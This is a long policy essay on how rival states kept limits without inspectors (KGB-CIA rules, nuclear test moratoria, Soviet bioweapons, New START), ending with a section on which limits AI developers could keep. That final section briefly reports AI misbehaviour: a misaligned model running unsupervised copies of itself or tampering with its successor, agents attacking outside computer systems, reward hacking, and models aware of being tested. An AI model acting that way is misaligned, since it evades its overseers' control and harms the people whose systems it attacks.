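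In 1983 the KGB approached Carl Gebhardt, the CIA station chief in Moscow, and proposed a secret channel for avoiding needless trouble, according to The Intercept's *The CIA Had a Rule Against Meeting the KGB Alone* (2018). The officers later called it the Gavrilov channel, after a nineteenth-century Russian poet. The CIA always sent at least two people, so that nobody could pass secrets to the KGB unobserved or be unfairly suspected of it. By 1989 the contacts had become formal enough to include a secure telephone line between the two headquarters. Much of the public account comes from a few connected people. Milton Bearden, who managed the CIA's side from 1989, wrote *The Main Enemy* with the journalist James Risen, who also wrote The Intercept's article.

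A KGB officer would have denied killing Welch whether or not the KGB had done it, so his denial was weak evidence by itself. But at the meeting the KGB learned which act had angered the CIA and how seriously the CIA took it. The meeting also gave the CIA an alternative to retaliating while it looked for evidence.

The case of Vitaly Yurchenko illustrates this use. He was a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1985, went home three months later and said that the CIA had drugged and kidnapped him. According to the 1988 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, this had to be false, and Moscow knew it, because the Soviets always retaliated quickly when they thought someone had broken the rules, and this time they had not. But the retired official quoted in The Moscow Times said the Soviets had "persuaded themselves" that the CIA was drugging and kidnapping their officers, and raised problems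 of this kind through the channel. If he is right, the Soviets believed the CIA had broken the rules and complained instead of retaliating, so the lack of retaliation is weak evidence that Yurchenko was lying.

### The arrest of Vladimir Galkin

The clearest test of an unwritten rule came after the Cold War and involved an arrest rather than a killing. On October 29, 1996, the FBI arrested Vladimir Galkin, a retired KGB officer, when he landed in New York on his way to a trade show. He had not hidden his former job on his visa application. Prosecutors accused him of trying to buy secrets about the American missile defence programme in 1990 and 1991.

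After the United States arrested a former KGB agent, Russian intelligence officials protested that the two countries' services had an unwritten agreement not to harass retired officers. The Jamestown Foundation reported that a former senior KGB officer suggested retaliating in kind against former CIA officials then doing research in Russian archives. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) said it had drawn up a list of Americans to arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-KGB Agent Detained by U.S. Returns to Moscow*, and the Russian prime minister raised the case with Vice President Al Gore. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two weeks after the arrest.

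The editorial in the Los Angeles Times repeated the official explanation that the FBI and CIA had miscommunicated. But the Justice Department (1996) said that the CIA had known about the arrest in advance and had raised concerns but not objected. The CIA later changed its mind and recommended dismissing the case in the national interest. A Justice official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Drops Charges Against Ex-Kgb Agent* complained that the CIA should have said so from the beginning. If the CIA had regarded the rule as firm, it would presumably have objected before the arrest. It seems to have recognized the rule's value again only after the Russian threat. The American government never publicly admitted that any such rule existed.

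### Exchanges, expulsions and Sergei Skripal

Rival services have also exchanged prisoners. The most famous early swap was that of Abel and Powers, on a bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam in 1962. Such a swap requires little trust, because each side releases its prisoner only when it sees the other doing the same. But the simultaneous release does not protect the freed prisoners afterwards.

Sergei Skripal, a colonel in Russian military intelligence (the GRU), had spied for Britain. Russia sentenced him to 13 years in prison but freed him in a 2010 prisoner swap, along with Vasilenko. In March 2018, GRU officers put a nerve agent on the door handle of his house in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but the poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorized the attack.

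Analysts disagree about whether the attack broke an old rule. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, wrote in The Moscow Times shortly after the poisoning that former spies were not usually targets, since what they know goes out of date. He blamed the growing role abroad of the FSB, a domestic police service that had never learned the rules of foreign espionage and whose aggression the other services felt they had to match. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, argued instead that Putin had revived the practices of the Cold War KGB. *War Without End* (Greene, Soldatov and Borogan, 2025) likewise describes Russia as combining Soviet practices with modern tactics. The second view fits the treatment of Cold War defectors better. Attacking Skripal after Russia had itself released him was newer, and it made every later swap less safe for the people freed.

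Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and Russia expelled 23 British ones. The United States then expelled 60 Russians, and Russia expelled 60 Americans. By matching the number, a government signals that its reprisal is complete, which Britain and Germany never managed to convey in 1940. Matching kept the quarrel from growing but was a weak deterrent. Galeotti had warned that expulsions no longer had much effect, and in 2019 a Russian gunman, Vadim Krasikov, murdered a Chechen exile in a Berlin park. Russia and Western countries also continued to exchange prisoners. In August 2024 they carried out their largest swap since the Cold War, which returned Krasikov to Russia.

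### Plots on American soil

Russian operations have since moved closer to the limit Devine described. He said in 2018 that Russia had carried out no such acts in the United States. Calder Walton's book *Spies* revealed in 2023 that Russia had advanced plans for an assassination there, according to The Cipher Brief's *How America Appeased Putin* (2026). The reported target was Alexander Poteyev, a former Russian intelligence officer who had worked for the CIA.

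In September 2026 American prosecutors charged five alleged members of a Russian intelligence network. According to NPR's *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US* (2026), the network asked a Venezuelan living in Brooklyn that summer to watch and then murder a Russian dissident. He agreed to take photographs but refused to kill. IntelNews' *US indicts members of Russian spy cell for plotting assassinations* (2026) reports that the network promised him up to $1,500 for the surveillance and offered $40,000 for the murder. These appear to be the first charges against named people for attempting an assassination on Russia's behalf on American soil.

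All five suspects remain at large, and no court has tested the accusations. Neither plot was aimed at a serving CIA officer, so the rule in its narrowest form may still hold. But recruiting and paying people online weakens one of the conditions behind it, because these recruits are not known opponents with long careers, and the service loses little if the police catch them.

The private channel is still open. CIA director John Ratcliffe travelled to Moscow in August 2026, the first known visit by an American spy chief since 2021, according to CNA's *US spy chief visits Russia for meetings, media reports* (2026). His Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin, confirmed the meeting and said there was "nothing special about it", The Moscow Times reported. Talking did not prevent the alleged plot in Brooklyn, which was under way in the same weeks.

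### Soviet pilots in the Korean War

Historians know much more about a breach that both superpowers hid from the public. From November 1950, Soviet pilots based in Manchuria fought American aircraft over North Korea. They wore Chinese uniforms and flew planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. Their commanders kept them away from the sea and the front line, where the Americans might capture a pilot who bailed out. They were not supposed to speak Russian on the radio, but in combat they often did, and American listeners heard them.

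Washington knew that Soviet pilots were killing American airmen but kept quiet about it. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that each government was helping the other to keep the war limited. If the American public had found out, it might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union, and American leaders might have found it hard to refuse. Moscow helped prevent that pressure by disguising its involvement, and Washington helped by not revealing it.

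In the simplest repeated games, a visible breach triggers punishment. Here the victim saw the breach, fought the pilots in the air and went no further, partly because its own public had not seen the breach. Germany did the opposite after the bombing of Freiburg, when it publicized a breach that had never happened. A rival that observes a breach privately can choose how to respond, but making a public accusation can commit it to retaliating.

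Carson's argument depends on what American leaders would have done if the secret had come out. They had other strong reasons to avoid a war with the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons and large armies in Europe, so they might have resisted the public pressure. Another drawback of the secrecy was that voters did not know the two superpowers' pilots were fighting each other.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

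Private companies can also observe breaches and publish what they find. On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The understanding included no inspections and did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

The American security company FireEye tested its effect by reviewing three and a half years of activity by 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It counted more than 70 network intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). MIT Technology Review reported that American intelligence officials quietly agreed that the number had fallen.

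But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) offered several other causes. Xi was bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for private jobs. In 2013 FireEye's Mandiant unit had publicly traced years of theft to one Chinese army unit. In May 2014 the United States indicted five officers, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions.

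The sharpest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before the agreement, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. This timing suggests that the threat of sanctions, or the preparations for the summit, sped up a decline already under way. The effect of the indictments is harder to assess. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, attributed the decline to them and to the embarrassment his own firm had caused, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* noted that none of the officers had appeared in an American court. FireEye also found no coordinated change among the groups that were still active, which is evidence against a single order from Beijing. Thirteen of these groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan in the nine months after the agreement.

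FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a group that had learned to hide would have looked like one that had stopped. Because the company sold protection against these attacks, it had no obvious motive to invent a decline, except that a decline was a convenient explanation for weak sales. It was about to cut its revenue forecast, and it told investors that smaller attacks were part of the reason, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

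The limit was hard to police because it depended on motive. The agreement forbade breaking into an aircraft manufacturer to help a Chinese competitor, but not to help the Chinese air force. Investigators can see which files the hackers took, but often not who will use them. Reciprocity was also weak. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway, so it gave up little, and it threatened sanctions rather than similar thefts.

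In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. American officials also accused China of violating the 2015 commitment. The hackers had allegedly broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach the firms' clients. Prosecutors said the campaign began in about 2014, so it had continued through the months when FireEye recorded the decline.

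## Arms restraint without inspection: nuclear tests, biological weapons and the 1991 withdrawals

Companies that suspected Chinese hackers could search their own computers for traces, but when rivals limit what they test or build at home, most of the evidence of a violation lies inside the other country. How much of it outsiders can see depends on the weapon. Instruments thousands of miles away can detect a large nuclear explosion, but a plant growing anthrax looks much like one making vaccines. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit both nuclear tests and biological weapons without inspectors. In 1991 they did the same with short-range nuclear warheads, which satellites cannot count once they are in a bunker.

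### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958, amid growing public fear of radioactive fallout, the Soviet government announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban.

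All three countries hurried to finish their tests, and the Soviet Union held its last one three days after the talks opened. They then stopped testing, although nobody had built any control posts. According to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a US Energy Department history, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to the date for the talks but not to a moratorium. The moratorium therefore rested mainly on public statements and on each side's expectation of what the other would do. In 1960 Khrushchev warned that if any country broke it, others would be "forced to take the same road".

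The test-ban talks stalled over inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted up to twenty visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. Khrushchev told Western diplomats that inspectors would be spies, but in his memoirs he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". German inspectors would have discovered a similar weakness in the Allied gas depots in 1943.

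In July 1961 a scientific panel told President John F. Kennedy that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly since 1958. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* concluded that a few underground tests in the kiloton range would very likely escape detection. Larger secret tests were also possible, but the cost and the risk of discovery would grow with their size. The panel thought that three or four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union the technological lead. It also found that none of the proposed American tests was so urgent that a reasonable delay would matter.

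### How the Soviet Union prepared in secret

By then the Soviet leadership had already decided to resume testing openly. On July 5 Khrushchev told Chen Yi, China's deputy premier, that the scientists would probably be ready in six weeks to two months. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961) shows that he planned to announce the tests beforehand and blame the West, and wanted strict secrecy until the announcement. He also told his own scientists of the decision that month. According to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet bomb designer, openly objected, saying that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security.

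At the end of July Khrushchev told the American disarmament adviser John McCloy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that he had so far put off deciding. In fact he had already decided, as his conversation with Chen Yi shows. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate from early September, put the decision in late July, at least three weeks too late, but correctly reported that work at the test sites had been under way "for many months".

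That work did not breach the moratorium, which covered explosions but not preparations. The United States was also considering resuming tests. Its military chiefs had urged Kennedy in February to test if the talks failed, and in a July poll Americans favoured testing by more than two to one. The September estimate suggested that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected Washington to resume first and take the blame. Each government so had reason to expect the moratorium to end soon, and in a repeated game that expectation weakens the case for holding back.

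France, which had never joined the moratorium, gave Moscow an excuse to resume testing when it tested a bomb in the Sahara in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator in Geneva warned that further French tests might compel his country to test again. A limit between two rivals is vulnerable to a third country that doesn't observe it, especially an ally of one of them.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on September 1 and set off 45 explosions in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, and one was the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons by Russian figures. The United States detected the tests at once, but that did not deter Khrushchev, who wanted the world to notice them. He had told Chen Yi that the tests would put pressure on the West in the Berlin crisis. A high chance of detection deters a government that needs to hide a breach, but not one that wants to frighten its rival.

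### What the head start was worth

The United States had dismantled most of its testing facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. It managed an underground test within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. According to a letter in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, American designers had also spent the moratorium concentrating on weapons they could trust without testing, while the Soviet designers seemed to have expected atmospheric tests from the outset.

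In a March 1962 broadcast, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority but had supplied enough data for two or three years of further work. He said more than half of the tests had served to develop new weapons. The Soviet Union had by then carried out 30 tests of one megaton or more, he said, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that Soviet designers were catching up in many areas, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*.

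Kennedy was announcing his own atmospheric tests that evening, so he had a reason to stress what the Soviet Union had gained. He also said American technology in smaller weapons was still unmatched. The July panel had expected the two countries to reach about the same level if both resumed testing. The Soviet head start was therefore probably real but temporary.

In the simple repeated game, a victim that sees a breach can retaliate in the next period. In 1961 the United States saw the breach immediately but needed months to reply in full. Suppose the victim needs k periods to get ready. The side that breaches then receives the temptation payoff T for k periods before the race begins, and even if every breach is visible, restraint holds only if

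δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the example's payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, restraint holds with a delay of up to six periods, but at seven, breaching becomes the better choice. At δ = 0.8, the limit is three periods. Better detection of explosions would not have helped, because the Soviet advantage came from months of work before the first test. An AI developer that kept improving an unreleased model during a pause would gain a similar lead.

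The victim of a breach can shorten its delay in responding by watching for preparations or by staying ready itself. Kennedy wanted inspection of preparations as well as tests, and promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He thought permanent readiness was impossible, because first-rate scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place. Yet in January 1963 he postponed underground tests during new talks while keeping the ability to resume at any time (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). He ruled out only another indefinite moratorium.

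The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute over inspectors by banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect breaches with its own instruments. It still allowed underground tests. The United States also adopted a policy of staying ready to test in the banned environments. The foreword to Ogle's history warned that by 1985 underground testing was preserving only a small fraction of the necessary capability. Even so, neither superpower has tested in the atmosphere since the treaty.

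### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. Neither step depended on what the Soviet Union did. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

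The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines, and did make some. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, about half the Soviet programme's staff. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By his account, a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tons of anthrax agent in one wartime production cycle.

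Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what was growing inside them. Vaccine factories also need fermenters, freeze-dryers and sealed laboratories, so an honest vaccine industry would have produced nearly the same signs as a weapons programme. In the repeated game, this means that f was almost as high as p.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Alibek said workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach and asked for an explanation in 1980, but it could not send investigators to the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's renunciation, found the Soviet account plausible for years. In 1992 he went to Sverdlovsk with a team, which worked out where the victims had been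 on the day of the accident and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Even a breach that killed dozens of people remained in dispute for thirteen years because outsiders could not examine the site.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts hid equipment and evaded questions. In early 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued after the convention, and in April he banned it. Alibek moved to the United States later that year. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to Western visitors, and the State Department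 has continued to accuse it of having an offensive programme.

One reason for the Soviet breach was that many of the people running the programme did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work, just as the Soviets were. The United States may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret American programme. In the Second World War, Germany's overestimate of Allied gas had made it less willing to use its own, but overestimating a rival's biological weapons was a reason to build more of them.

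Accurate information might not have been enough to stop the programme. Alibek toured American sites in December 1991, saw abandoned buildings and concluded that the Americans had given up biological weapons. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying the opposite.

### Why the United States did not respond in kind

For most of this period the American government did not know how large the Soviet programme was. That cannot fully explain its restraint, because it still did not restart its own programme after Pasechnik defected. Nixon had given up biological weapons partly because he saw little use for them. They were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. He reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

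Nixon also stopped production of chemical weapons in 1969, but the United States resumed it in 1987, citing the Soviet stockpile. So it was willing to match the Soviet Union when its armed forces wanted a weapon and no treaty banned making it. For biological weapons, by contrast, the United States probably considered the temptation payoff T lower than the reward R, whatever the Soviet Union did.

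By 1990 retaliation would also have harmed other American interests. President George H. W. Bush was negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear arms and German unification, and a public accusation might have helped Gorbachev's opponents at home. A new American programme would have taken years to build and would have wrecked the convention, making it easier for weaker countries to seek a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Private pressure and visits were much less damaging to these interests.

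The Soviet Union therefore had a long head start but gained little from it, since it never found a use for these weapons worth the risk of nuclear war. The case is good evidence that a state can hide an enormous breach of a treaty that has no inspectors. It is weaker evidence on whether reciprocity works, because American restraint never depended on Soviet restraint, and Soviet leaders had no American biological programme to fear if they complied.

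### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch calls the approach "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush acted without waiting for the Soviet Union but challenged it to take similar steps. Gorbachev replied eight days later. Bush and Yeltsin each announced further measures in January 1992.

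Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,150 weapons, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises and also pledged to destroy nuclear mines. Yeltsin said Russia would also destroy a third of its sea-based tactical warheads, half of its warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and half of its warheads for tactical aircraft. The research organization NTI estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals so far. According to Koch, the total American nuclear stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994.

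Outsiders could confirm only part of the 1991 withdrawals. South Korea announced in December 1991 that no nuclear weapons remained on its territory, and the other former Soviet republics could see the tactical warheads leaving for Russia. But no outsider could count the warheads in Russian storage, and Russia never published its starting numbers, so other countries could not check whether it had destroyed a third or a half. Unless a withdrawn warhead has been destroyed, its owner could return it to service.

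In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully carried out its promises on ground-based weapons. Russia replied that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not legal obligations. Outside estimates since then have put its stockpile at 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, many more than the United States has. Putin's predecessors had brought all such warheads back to Russia, but in 2023 he announced that Russia had stationed some in Belarus.

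So large a reduction was possible, even though cheating would have been hard to see, because neither side had much reason to cheat on most of these weapons. The American artillery shells had been meant for a war in Germany, which was now united, and the Soviet leaders feared losing control of warheads as their country fell apart. Each government would probably have made many of the cuts even if the other had made fewer. Tactical weapons became more valuable to Russia as its conventional forces weakened in the 1990s. The doubts about its compliance concern the weapons it had the most reason to keep.

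### After New START

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each. It allowed up to eighteen inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. It still kept to the limits, according to *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026). The two countries were therefore already relying on each other's restraint without inspections when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

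In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the New START limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump first called this a good idea, but by January he said, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Today, *Trump on New START*, 2026). On the treaty's last day, the press reported that negotiators had discussed a six-month informal understanding. Hours later Trump called for a new, "modernized" treaty instead (Albertson, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, 2026).

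Washington never formally answered Putin's offer. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. On February 6, an American official, Thomas DiNanno, had said that the United States could deploy more weapons from storage if the president ordered it. He also called Russia's lead in tactical weapons, left over from the 1991 withdrawals, an "intolerable disadvantage".

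Little changed for the next nine months. In August a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said the two governments were holding no dialogue. In September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On November 11 Russia and its allies said they regretted that the two sides had not preserved the status quo (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits.

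In *The 700 Club* (2026), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis proposes as a next step that each of the three presidents pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do. By his figures, all three countries are already below that number.

| Country | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | September 2022 |
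| Russia | 540 | September 2022 |
| China | About 492, or 642 if every launcher is loaded | 2025 |

Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, so the pledge would need no inspectors. It would not limit warheads, and many missiles can carry more warheads than they do now. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading extra warheads if Washington began a race. Both countries have spare warheads in storage, so much of the preparation for a breach is already done. Without inspectors, a rival might not notice the loading until it was well advanced. Lewis presents the pledge as a way to gain time for talks before the three governments commit to larger forces.

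### Where nuclear testing stands

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It has 179 ratifications but has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The largest nuclear powers have nevertheless observed a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

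On October 29, 2025, Trump ordered the US military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and later statements from his government did not settle the matter (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Putin answered a week later that Russia would keep to the ban but would respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a full test. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*). The moratorium on full-scale tests was still in place that month.

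The United States has a selfish reason not to resume full nuclear tests. It tested more than any other country before the 1990s, and experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expect that if it resumed, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

Very small tests are harder to detect. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, and American officials suspect China of doing this. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognize such tests. If the United States responded to the suspected Chinese tests with small ones of its own, it could call them equal treatment, but Russia and China might see them as the first breach of the moratorium.

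## Which limits AI developers could keep and what rivals could see

AI developers can keep a limit without inspectors only if they can recognize it without negotiating its details and a breach produces some sign that a rival can see in time to respond. Training a stronger model leaves no trace comparable to the ground tremor from even a muffled nuclear test, because a developer does it on computers it already runs for other purposes. The limits proposed so far vary widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

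### Delaying public release

A delay in releasing new models comes closest to the clarity of "no gas". A model is either on sale or it isn't, and competitors would learn of a breach the same day.

Developers use new models themselves long before they sell them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports scores that Anthropic published in December for three models it had never released. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 179.4. Competitors who tested Fable 5.2 were therefore testing a weaker model than one Anthropic had in September.

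A developer that kept to a release delay could still train models and use them in its own research, but its rivals would lose their best evidence of its progress. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium had a similar gap, since it covered explosions but not test preparations.

Undisclosed internal use also worries safety researchers for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could run unsupervised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor, long before anyone outside tests it. The evaluation organization METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release. California's SB 53, passed that year, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but competitors don't see these summaries.

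### Capping training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The obvious cap is 10²⁶ operations, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define a frontier model. Developers could adopt this cap without negotiating, much as armies took their rule on gas from the Geneva Protocol.

A cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run might not restrain developers. The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 4 article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's account of it, better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer might be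 able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single run, even if it set no limit on its own pace.

Outsiders had mostly overestimated training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public clues such as prices, revised his figures in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is at least three times too high if Anthropic's statement covers them, as he thinks it probably does. He also noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the statement says "most".

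An error of this size affects bargaining as well as detection. If Anthropic had offered in the summer of 2026 to stay below 10²⁶, competitors would probably have seen the offer as a serious sacrifice, though it would have constrained only Anthropic's largest models, if any.

A lower cap on training compute would restrain more models but would also be easier to breach unnoticed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, beyond the reach of regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for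 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ would occupy about 2,900. Those 2,900 chips need about 4 megawatts of power, which many ordinary commercial data centres could supply.

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this is a reason to limit a company's total research compute. METR had attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI, but in Tadepalli's model, where progress depends on both labour and compute, AI's share falls below half once he counts the growth in research compute.

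Rivals can use a developer's total compute to judge what it could do, but total compute does not reliably show whether the developer is holding back. Rivals can at best estimate how many chips it has, and they cannot see how it divides them between customers and research.

### Setting a capability threshold

A limit on what models can do would still hold as algorithms improve. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of his company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. He proposed that each developer promise not to go below a common loss limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a single number, it does not top out as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the riskier stage of training.

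Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's losses too, but he objected to using loss as the limit. His main objection was that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as figures for four older OpenAI models show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
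| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. METR found a similar mismatch in newer models. OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, but the capability index had not sped up comparably.

Kaplan also noted that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of training. Customers don't pay for low loss, but to look worse on the capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called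 this preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested.

Competitors could not check each other's model losses. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, which no outsider has, and Anthropic's figures are on a different scale.

Outsiders can calculate a capability score for any model on sale, but not for an unreleased one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the public version of the index to find that progress sped up by about 90% starting in April 2024. But Epoch AI's score of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about as wide as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model, so rivals could easily disagree about whether a model near a capability limit had crossed it.

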